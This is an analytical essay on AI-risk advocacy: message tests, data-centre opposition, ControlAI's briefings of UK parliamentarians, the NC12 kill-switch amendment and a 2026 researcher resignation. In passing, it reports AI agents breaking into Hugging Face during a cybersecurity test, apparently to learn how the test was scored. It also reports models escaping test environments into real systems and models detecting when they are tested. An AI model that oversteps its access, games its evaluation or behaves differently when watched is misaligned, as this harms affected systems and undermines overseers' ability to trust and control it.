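In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. More details had come out by the second round, and Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

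The script that worked best began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the break-in, followed by the risks that people could use AI to cause mass harm or that AI itself could threaten humanity. It ended with specific rules, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch".

But the incident was not the only change between rounds. Engagious also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. In the new script, it also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could the news coverage between the rounds. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. The most confident speaker in a focus group can also sway the others.

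The example also has to be presented accurately. A METR investigation found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how their test was scored. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can do serious damage their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that AI would try to kill people. A script that moves from the first claim to the second in a few sentences may persuade people partly because they don't notice how large the step is.

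One result that doesn't depend on the incident is that people in the first round supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The conservatives who accepted regulation did so grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. In the second round, some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Campaigners may be able to win support for testing and incident reports without convincing anyone of the extinction risk, but they probably need to convince people of it to win support for a halt to superintelligence.

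### After the survey ends

None of these tests shows how long an effect lasts. Kalla and Broockman's review of election campaigns found that early persuasion often disappeared before the vote, and a regulation bill can take years. To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers would need to question the same people again weeks later, ideally without reminding them of the message. Larger samples, such as the 8,255 people the FrameWorks Institute recruited for its study of AI messages in May 2026, make the ranking less sensitive to chance but don't replace this follow-up.

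Survey participants usually hear only one side, whereas in real life opponents reply, often with a bigger budget. Engagious did test a techno-optimistic script and found that people doubted its promises about health, food production and the economy, and didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, but it shows only that one script was weak. An industry group with $125 million can test many scripts and use the best one, and it could choose to talk about China instead. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups already worried that if America restrained itself, China would still be unconstrained.

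A survey before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 has more basic problems. People chose to attend, so they were probably more interested in AI than most, and perhaps more willing to be persuaded. The survey had no control group to show how answers would have changed without the talk. People can also change their answers because they are asked the same questions twice or want to be polite to the speaker.

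If some people leave before filling in the second form, opinion can appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose 100 people fill in the first form and 40 say AI could cause extinction. Then 40 people leave early, 4 who said this and 36 who didn't. Of the 60 who remain, 36 think AI could cause extinction, so the share has risen from 40% to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. Matching each person's two answers would remove this error, but the survey would still lack a control group. Such a survey can show what interested people say at the end of a talk, but not how much the talk changed their views or how it would affect people who didn't want to attend.

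### Data centres and the advantage of a local vote

Opposition to data centres can be compared with the experimental results, since it shows what people do outside a study. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Opponents mostly gave environmental reasons such as water, energy, noise and pollution, and many objected that nobody had asked the community for consent.

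Many people have acted on their opposition to data centres. ZNetwork reports that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Seattle's council adopted a moratorium after residents sent it over 96,000 emails. According to estimates, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These sums include both delays and cancellations, and some projects may have moved elsewhere.

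On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

This matches the British ranking, with environmental harm at the top. The largest protest devoted to AI risk, a march in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. Supporters of leading with nearby harms also contrast this turnout with the crowds at planning meetings, but the contrast is limited evidence for their view. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. The march wasn't a clean measure of how many people warnings about extinction can mobilise, and it also shows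 that present harms don't automatically draw a crowd. It is also a limited test of public willingness to act, because marching takes an afternoon, much longer than voting or sending an email.

The larger difficulty is that people near a proposed data centre face a nearby harm and also have a decision they can win. An official has to decide on a permit by a certain date and may face election, and people can see that a refusal ends the matter. Someone worried about losing a job to AI has no such decision to influence. If nearness were enough, job losses should mobilise people about as well as data centres do. Job losses scored 58 in the British trial, and people in the American focus groups rarely saw them as political.

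Two European cases allow a rough test, because residents faced similar projects but had different chances to decide. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, voters and their representatives had several chances to reject a data centre proposed by Meta, which would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Campaigners lost the first council vote in December 2021, but a party opposed to the project then won a majority in local elections, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022.

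In Ireland, objectors challenged the approval of an Apple data centre up to the Supreme Court, and Apple dropped the project in 2018. The government then used legislation to let large applications bypass local councils. Campaigners built a coalition around a national moratorium bill, but it was the grid operator, fearing blackouts, that imposed a pause in 2021. The pause lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23% of Irish electricity in the year before ZNetwork's article, up from 5% a decade earlier, so the harm remained, but residents had fewer local decisions to contest.

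This comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much they depend on American technology companies. But having a decision that people could win seems to explain at least part of what supporters attribute to nearness. The video that produced more than 2,000 emails to representatives through ControlAI's tool also suggests this, since it wasn't about a local building site but gave viewers one definite thing to do.

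A proper experiment would vary the harm and the decision separately. Some residents would read about water use and others about extinction. Within each group, half would learn of a council vote next month and the other half of a national policy with no date. If the extinction message did nearly as well as the water message when both came with a council vote, campaigners should shift some of their time from choosing which harm to describe to finding upcoming decisions.

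The ballot results are also weaker evidence of opposition to AI than they appear. Opponents probably get measures onto the ballot mostly where they are already organised and expect to win. A voter who dislikes noise and higher electricity bills might have voted the same way on a steelworks. Some of these voters surely object to AI too, but the measures were about construction, and nobody knows how many would turn out for a bill on testing AI models.

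### Whether to lead with the harm that mobilises most

If the rankings are right, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction can get far more people to act by talking about something else. Trippenbach and colleagues think the campaigner should do so. They argue that the public sees AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, and that different complaints can add up to a general demand for policy. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single environmental agenda.

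Wider safeguards would come from rules that serve several purposes. After a chatbot contributes to a child's death, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same requirements to look for catastrophic dangers. Britain's Online Safety Act partly supports this idea. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell helped build pressure for the Act, which covers much more than the content she had seen, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But expanding from one kind of online harm to others is a smaller step than expanding from child safety to loss of control over AI.

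Lawmakers can also pass wider safeguards without starting from chatbots, as they did in California. In 2025 the state passed a law on companion chatbots and, separately, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 grew out of the vetoed SB 1047.

How well the strategy works probably depends on the harm. The people and powers needed to test a chatbot for its effects on children could also be used to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but limiting a data centre's water use does not require them. The environmental message, which scored highest in Britain, therefore leads less directly to safeguards against catastrophe than messages about children do, unless the aim is to slow AI down by making data centres hard to build. Even then, companies can build them in another state or country.

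Trippenbach and colleagues recognise much of this. They expect no automatic spillover, and warn that lawmakers might stop at parental controls or warning labels, which would calm the public without building any capacity to govern AI. They also worry that companies could dismiss the subject as a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must deliberately connect each complaint to broader rules.

Critics doubt that campaigners will have that much control. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one of them argues that more skilled political actors will take over the political will that a broad "stop AI" movement is gathering. In the critic's hypothetical example, AI companies set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and use the panel to block everyone else while continuing their own work. The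 danger is greater if supporters joined because of water or electricity prices, since they would have little reason to notice that the rules on dangerous research were ineffective.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, opposes any attempt to organise public concern into a constituency. Another risk is that AI becomes a partisan subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that included real petitions on Change.org. They conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. This is a problem for any campaign that tries to raise the political stakes, though probably more so for messages about inequality, which are already associated with one political side, than for messages about children, which appeal to both.

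The objection from honesty would apply even if the strategy worked. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about water gives the public a false account of why the campaign exists. One test of whether the nearby harm is a pretext is what the campaigner would do if somebody solved it. If a company built a silent data centre that used no drinking water and paid for its own power, a campaigner who cared about the town would be satisfied, while one who cared about extinction would look for another reason to object. Listeners who later discover the pretext may stop trusting the campaigner about either subject.

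A speaker can honestly start with a harm they worry about and then go on to the others, as the Engagious script does. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines don't make people noticeably less concerned about present harms, which suggests that a message can name both without much reducing that concern. But the order can mislead people about which harm the speaker considers most important. The speaker could avoid this with a single sentence, such as "I'm worried about your electricity bill, but what worries me most is losing control of these systems." None of the studies tested a message with such a sentence.

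Choosing the most mobilising harm can also make a campaign less accurate. If environmental damage gets the strongest response, campaigners have a reason to use the most alarming figure for water consumption. In one of the most popular videos from the Berkeley bootcamp, the maker disputed common claims about how much water AI uses. A message test measures only how much a claim moves people, so a false claim can win. Somebody has to check the facts before the test begins, because afterwards the campaign will have a strong reason to keep the winning message.

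## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

Human extinction came last in both experiments that ranked harms, but the campaign group ControlAI leads with it, mostly when addressing a different audience. Since late 2024 its staff have met members of parliaments one at a time, told them that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and asked them to publicly support rules. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words". The group also won't back policies that do nothing about the risk of extinction, and on a page about its American work it gives a moratorium on data centres as an example.

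### From a cold email to an amendment

The most detailed account of the method is a 2026 evaluation by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI first contacts politicians it has no connection with. Those who agree to meet are briefed, online or in person, by one of about three policy advisers, who asks them to sign a statement. ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly about the danger, and finally to act in parliament by calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

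A briefing that only explained the risk would be public sense-making. It becomes advocacy when the adviser asks for a signature, and helping an MP write an amendment is both lobbying and policy work. The boundary between explaining and advocating is less clear in practice because the same person does both, and so has a reason to present the evidence in the way most likely to persuade the lawmaker.

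The first of the statement's three short paragraphs says, correctly, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, as they did in 2023. The second praises specialised AI for science and public services but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This presents a forecast as a fact, although experts disagree about how likely this outcome is. An adviser may explain the disagreement in the meeting, but the signed text doesn't mention it.

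In the third paragraph, the signatories ask Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. This is much less than ControlAI's goal of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so a politician who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign in good conscience. The request is especially easy for Labour MPs to support because they are asking their own government to keep a promise from their party's 2024 manifesto.

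### Who signed, and why

By ControlAI's count, it met 84 parliamentarians between November 2024 and May 2025, and about one in three supported the campaign. By 5 May 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not supported the cause before their meeting, about 48.5% went on to sign. The advisers may have become more persuasive over the year, but AI was also in the news more, and some politicians they met early on may have taken months to decide.

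If ControlAI held 160 meetings, each with a different politician who did not yet support it, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 unexplained. Those signers must have signed by email, signed before their meeting began, or already agreed with the cause. Most signatures therefore probably came through meetings, but for perhaps a third of them the briefing was not what persuaded the politician.

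Emails from constituents account for only a few of the signatures. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British, and gives them tools for writing to politicians. The British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with about 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two meetings. At that rate, the 2,000 emails prompted by the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures if they had all gone to British politicians.

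But a meeting takes far more staff time than an email. Three advisers working for 16 months put in 48 months of work, or about six working days per meeting, including outreach and follow-up. An online tool costs roughly the same to run whether 10,000 people use it or 100,000. Some emails may also have helped persuade a politician to meet, with the results then attributed to the meeting alone.

PauseAI UK was also talking to these politicians. PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped organise a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, and coordinated a letter that more than 60 politicians signed. According to Westminster Brief, the speaker who opened the debate thanked two people from PauseAI and encouraged all MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. Some of ControlAI's signatories had probably heard the case from someone else first, and a few might have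 taken a public position without ControlAI.

### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, all well known and relatively successful. Six of the campaigns' totals count parliamentarians, one counts pledges from voters, and one counts pledges from local councillors. The rates in this table are each campaign's total divided by its length, and then by the number of full-time staff who dealt with parliament.

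| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Per year | Per staff-year | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 94 | 31 | A statement calling for binding rules |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 45 | 22 to 45 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 | A referendum on the European Union |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 118 | 6 to 12 | An early day motion |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 17 | 8 to 33 | Open letters against net zero policies |
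| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 9 | 2 to 3 | Broad environmental principles |
| Results UK | 375 | 9 | 1 to 2 | Membership of all-party groups |

ControlAI collected signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it is unclear which collected more per staff-year. ControlAI's three advisers worked for 16 months, or four staff-years, and collected 125 signatures, about 31 per staff-year. Zero Hour had one or two such staff for five and a half years.

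Counting only parliamentary staff makes Zero Hour look more efficient than it is, because it relies on pressure from constituents, who do much of the persuading unpaid. If all staff and volunteers are counted, ControlAI got 6 to 10 signatures per person per year and Zero Hour about 3. But this count understates ControlAI's efficiency, because many of its staff work on the media or on other countries.

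ControlAI's lead in speed also depends on counting peers and devolved politicians. It had signed up about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up 192 MPs, also at 35 a year, and the People's Pledge signed up 87 in about its first 12 months. Per staff-year, ControlAI signed up about 12 MPs and Zero Hour between 17 and 35. MPs' support matters more because the Lords can usually only delay a bill that the Commons wants, and devolved politicians have no vote at Westminster.

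The comparison with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which got 6.8% of all local councillors to sign a pledge in two months, has a similar problem. The evaluation gives ControlAI's share of parliamentarians as 8.9%, but that figure seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories, including 32 devolved politicians, by the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. Without those 32, the share is about 6.6%.

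The requests also differed. The evaluation rates ControlAI's as a high commitment, like Zero Hour's, but its example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, and ControlAI's statement names no bill. In one respect, supporting the statement is a greater commitment than supporting an early day motion, because politicians must sign a warning that many colleagues may find strange.

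That strangeness is the best reason to be impressed by ControlAI's total. By the time Zero Hour started, Britain had a climate law with a net zero target, and Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But a new issue also has advantages, since the parties had no settled positions on superintelligence for an MP to contradict. Ruthenis argues that people are easiest to persuade the first time they hear a case, which might apply to politicians too.

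The evaluation is not independent. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and much of the data came from ControlAI, which had a chance to comment on the draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose this and invite criticism. They also conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Their comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, which would require knowing what each signature cost and how much it reduced the risk.

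### What a signature costs

A backbencher, meaning a member without a government post, risks little by signing. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to vote for anything, and few constituents will hear about it. The main risk is looking foolish, which was presumably highest for the first few signatories and fell as the list grew.

Debates also require little commitment from lawmakers. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group "sparked" two in the House of Lords. In a parliamentary debate on superintelligent AI in January 2026, one speaker asked the government to consider a moratorium and an international agreement, according to Westminster Brief. That request went well beyond ControlAI's statement, but members don't normally vote at the end of such a debate.

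Politicians who vote against their party can lose a chance of promotion. In October 2011, during the People's Pledge campaign, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum on the European Union. ControlAI's supporters have not faced a comparable test. Ministers can hardly add their names to its list of supporters, because they have to support the government's policy in public, so the list mostly shows the views of people who don't decide that policy.

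### The "kill switch" amendment

An amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could have provided such a test. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI, proposed it as NC12 on 18 March 2026. ControlAI helped draft it, and Computer Weekly named the group as a backer. Its 11 co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent.

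UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government make regulations allowing a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A risk of large-scale disruption to essential services, or of severe, large-scale harm to human life, would have qualified as catastrophic.

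The amendment also limited the power. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and the High Court could cancel government action against an operator or award compensation. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises.

It would have done little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. An emergency had to involve an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a model that escaped from a company's laboratory before release would apparently not have counted. The part closest to ControlAI's main concern was a duty to report every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could have been the first definition of superintelligence in law.

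MPs never voted on NC12. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Sobel argued for it on 16 June, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and saying that a few data centres could comply at little cost. He then said "I will not be pushing it to a vote" and suggested that the minister might consider adding it to the bill. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs rejected three other amendments that day, and the bill passed its third reading.

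Sobel's decision probably spared the sponsors a heavy defeat. One of the rejected amendments, which would have required a strategy to address reliance on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255. To reverse a result like that, 90 MPs would have to change sides, about twice as many as had signed ControlAI's statement. But without a vote, nobody knows how many of the signatories would have opposed the government.

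The idea came back in September, when peers called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected it within days. According to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if the same systems were still available or developed elsewhere.

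On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

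On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help prevent AI security incidents from recurring, and that more detailed rules and an industry consultation will follow. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

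NC12 may have contributed to this, since four months earlier Sobel had asked the minister to put something similar into the same bill. PauseAI UK had also sent written evidence on the bill in January, two months before NC12. Between June and October, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and public alarm about AI grew sharply, which might have led the government to act even without any of the campaigners. The order of events can't separate these explanations, but evidence from the officials who wrote the amendment could help.

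### Access to ministers

The government's amendment also shows why ministers may matter more than backbenchers. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and can usually count on a majority, so a minister can normally add a clause to a bill, while a backbencher usually has to persuade a minister or organise a rebellion.

AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters in official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, had 314, or nearly five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all organisations outside the industry combined. Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms.

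According to the evaluation, this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because companies mostly seek out ministers and ControlAI mostly seeks out parliamentarians, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, though. The 530 figure is a minimum because it excludes informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers. Hearing from companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't by itself show undue influence.

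An AI-related meeting between a minister and a company may be about a new data centre or software for hospitals and never touch on safety rules. The count is good evidence that ministers hear far more from the industry than from its critics, but much weaker evidence that the industry talked them out of regulation.

### The case for awareness first

ControlAI's theory of change starts from the fact that most decision-makers and most of the public know little about the danger of superintelligence, which Andrea calls the "awareness gap". Preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic effort and attention over many years. Andrea argues that countries won't commit these resources, or stay vigilant when politics or the economy changes, unless the people in charge are really convinced of the danger, so informing decision-makers and the public has to come first.

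According to this theory, once enough of them understand, governments could ban superintelligence at home and agree on an international ban modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation. A coalition of countries could then enforce the ban with inspections and sanctions.

The British results give some support to the first step. Many politicians had never heard of the danger before their meeting, and about half of those not already on ControlAI's side then signed. That suggests many had been silent because nobody had made the case to them. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email, so the share who sign may fall as ControlAI works through the rest of Parliament.

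The government's refusal has less to do with awareness. It objected to the kill switch because it thought Britain couldn't achieve much alone, and even someone very worried about AI could believe that. ControlAI proposes a coalition of countries in response, and the September letter asked Burnham to start building one. But every government can give the same reason for waiting, and ControlAI's experience so far doesn't show how to get the first few to act.

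ControlAI has since taken its briefings to other countries. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Andrea says the hearings resulted from ControlAI's work, and lists witnesses from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, where its work is at an earlier stage.

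In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, with about 1.2 full-time staff. The British conversion rate doesn't apply to these briefings, because many were with aides, who can't commit the members they work for. ControlAI also asks for more in the United States, where it openly calls for a global ban on superintelligence. It says it has helped people send American officials more than 195,000 messages supporting a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence now exist in both countries.

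ControlAI's evidence therefore extends to the sixth link in the chain from exposure to enforcement, where lawmakers take up an issue. The evidence is strongest for NC12, because ControlAI's part in the drafting is documented. It is weaker for the debates and hearings, where mainly ControlAI and its allies credit its work. No government has adopted a rule that anyone can trace to the briefings.

The campaign's effect became harder to isolate later in 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was to open the first debate on the subject in the main Commons chamber on 19 November. Lake had co-sponsored amendment NC12 months earlier, so his interest predated the autumn's news. But when he explained why the debate was urgent, he cited AI systems that had broken into companies and government systems, and a warning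 from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic.

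## The resignation of September 2026 and the attention that followed

Lake was almost certainly referring to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His warning reached far more people than earlier resignations over AI safety had. In the following weeks Congress, the White House and the AI companies all made announcements about safety, but some of them had been working on the subject before he posted.

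### From July to December

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies then signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). In August, the White House gave a handful of companies an outline of a voluntary scheme for vetting new models.

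Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He argued that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call that work fake. Coxon also argued that researchers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build advanced AI systems.

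Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. (Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" but that Anthropic was trying its best, so Hubinger did not agree with Coxon that the company was behaving irresponsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

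OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned.

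Coxon was due to testify on 5 October before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The council's speaker had invited him, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law.

### Why this warning spread

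Coxon's first post had nearly 76 million views overnight and more than 115 million by the next day, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). News reports treated the number of views as a number of people, and Lichtenberg treated it as a number of accounts, but view counts include repeat views.

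Other insiders had issued similar warnings. Jan Leike also accused OpenAI of neglecting safety when he resigned in May 2024, and his resignation got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he resigned in February 2026, and his resignation got about 1 million views in two days. Both had more responsibility for safety than Coxon, whose job was to help make models more capable. Insider status alone therefore can't explain the difference in attention.

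Coxon's financial sacrifice may have helped the story last. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Most researchers who had left other companies over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. But the interview took place the day after the resignation, when the post had already spread widely, so the sacrifice can't explain how the story began.

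Hubinger replied early enough to have helped from the start. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". A company will find it much harder to describe a former employee as disgruntled or mistaken when the person in charge of the relevant research agrees with the central claim. ContentGrip, which writes for marketing staff, considers this the part of the story that hurt Anthropic most.

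The summer's incidents are probably the biggest difference between February and September. Sharma had warned about a danger that most people could only imagine. By the time Coxon posted, two companies had admitted to losing control of models in tests, and he cited those events in his warning. This fits the Engagious focus groups, where an account of the break-in worked better than warnings from executives. Lichtenberg adds that opposition to data centres had turned many people against the industry between the two resignations.

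Luck may also explain much of the attention Coxon received. Lichtenberg cites economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

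A small difference in how readily people share a post can separate a modest success from an enormous one. Suppose a post first reaches 600,000 viewers, and every 100 viewers bring in another 90 by sharing it. Those 90 bring in 81, and so on, so the total is 600,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 6 million. If every 100 viewers bring in 99.6 instead, the total is 600,000 / (1 − 0.996), or 150 million. An increase of about 11% in sharing makes the audience 25 times larger. Real platforms also recommend posts that are already popular, which widens the gap further. Campaigners who study Coxon's wording to explain his success may therefore be mistaken, because the difference may have come mostly from the month he chose and from chance.

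### What Coxon knew, and what planning would change

Coxon's warning was an informed judgement about where competition would lead. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he did not reveal any misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His concern was that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in the future.

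Some of his claims were also more certain than the evidence allows. His claim that AI systems "will soon be superhuman" and able to "hack anything" is a forecast. He also wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, although AI researchers disagree widely about this. Hubinger's statement was more measured, because it gave a probability and a time frame and presented both as a personal view.

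The time frame still changed as people repeated it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs until 2036, but paddo's summary puts the estimate at more than 10% "this decade", which has only about four years left. Coxon had said that something could happen within the shorter period, but gave no probability. Someone who combined the two posts could conclude that Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither of them had said.

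The announcement was at least partly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the resignation alongside Coxon's posts, so somebody must have spoken to the paper beforehand. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) goes much further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, arguing that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the companies with that view and resigned as part of an organised network's media strategy. He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". (Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk.)

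Obsolete dismisses the idea of a manufactured campaign, arguing that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. That is a good argument against the claim that somebody manufactured the response, but it doesn't rule out help with the launch, since organisers can plan an announcement carefully and still need luck for it to spread.

Professional help with timing or wording would not affect the truth of most of the factual claims, such as whether Coxon gave up his shares or that the break-in at Hugging Face happened. But it would weaken the impression that he had acted alone and on impulse, which may have been part of the appeal. It would also give readers reason to examine alarming phrases more closely, because an adviser might have chosen them for effect. Coxon could have addressed most of these concerns by saying who had helped him.

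If Coxon already held his views when he was hired, that matters more than whether he had help. Suppose one researcher joins an AI company believing there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and leaves believing there is a 30% chance. Something changed that researcher's mind, possibly something only employees can see. If another researcher believed the chance was 30% both on joining and on leaving, outsiders learn much less about the company from the resignation. The second researcher may be just as right about the danger, but people who treat the departure as new evidence from inside the company would be giving too much weight to an opinion the researcher already held.

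Coxon told Axios about some experiences that do depend on access. He said models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But AI companies had published similar findings about their own models, so this was not new to specialists.

### Whether warnings are marketing

AI companies have often warned about the dangers of their own technology. Sceptics think they do so partly to make their products seem all-powerful, and Marcus made a version of this argument about *AI 2027*. A financial motive is plausible, because an investor who believes a company will soon build a superhuman system might pay more for its shares. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and ContentGrip cites a possible valuation of about $2 trillion.

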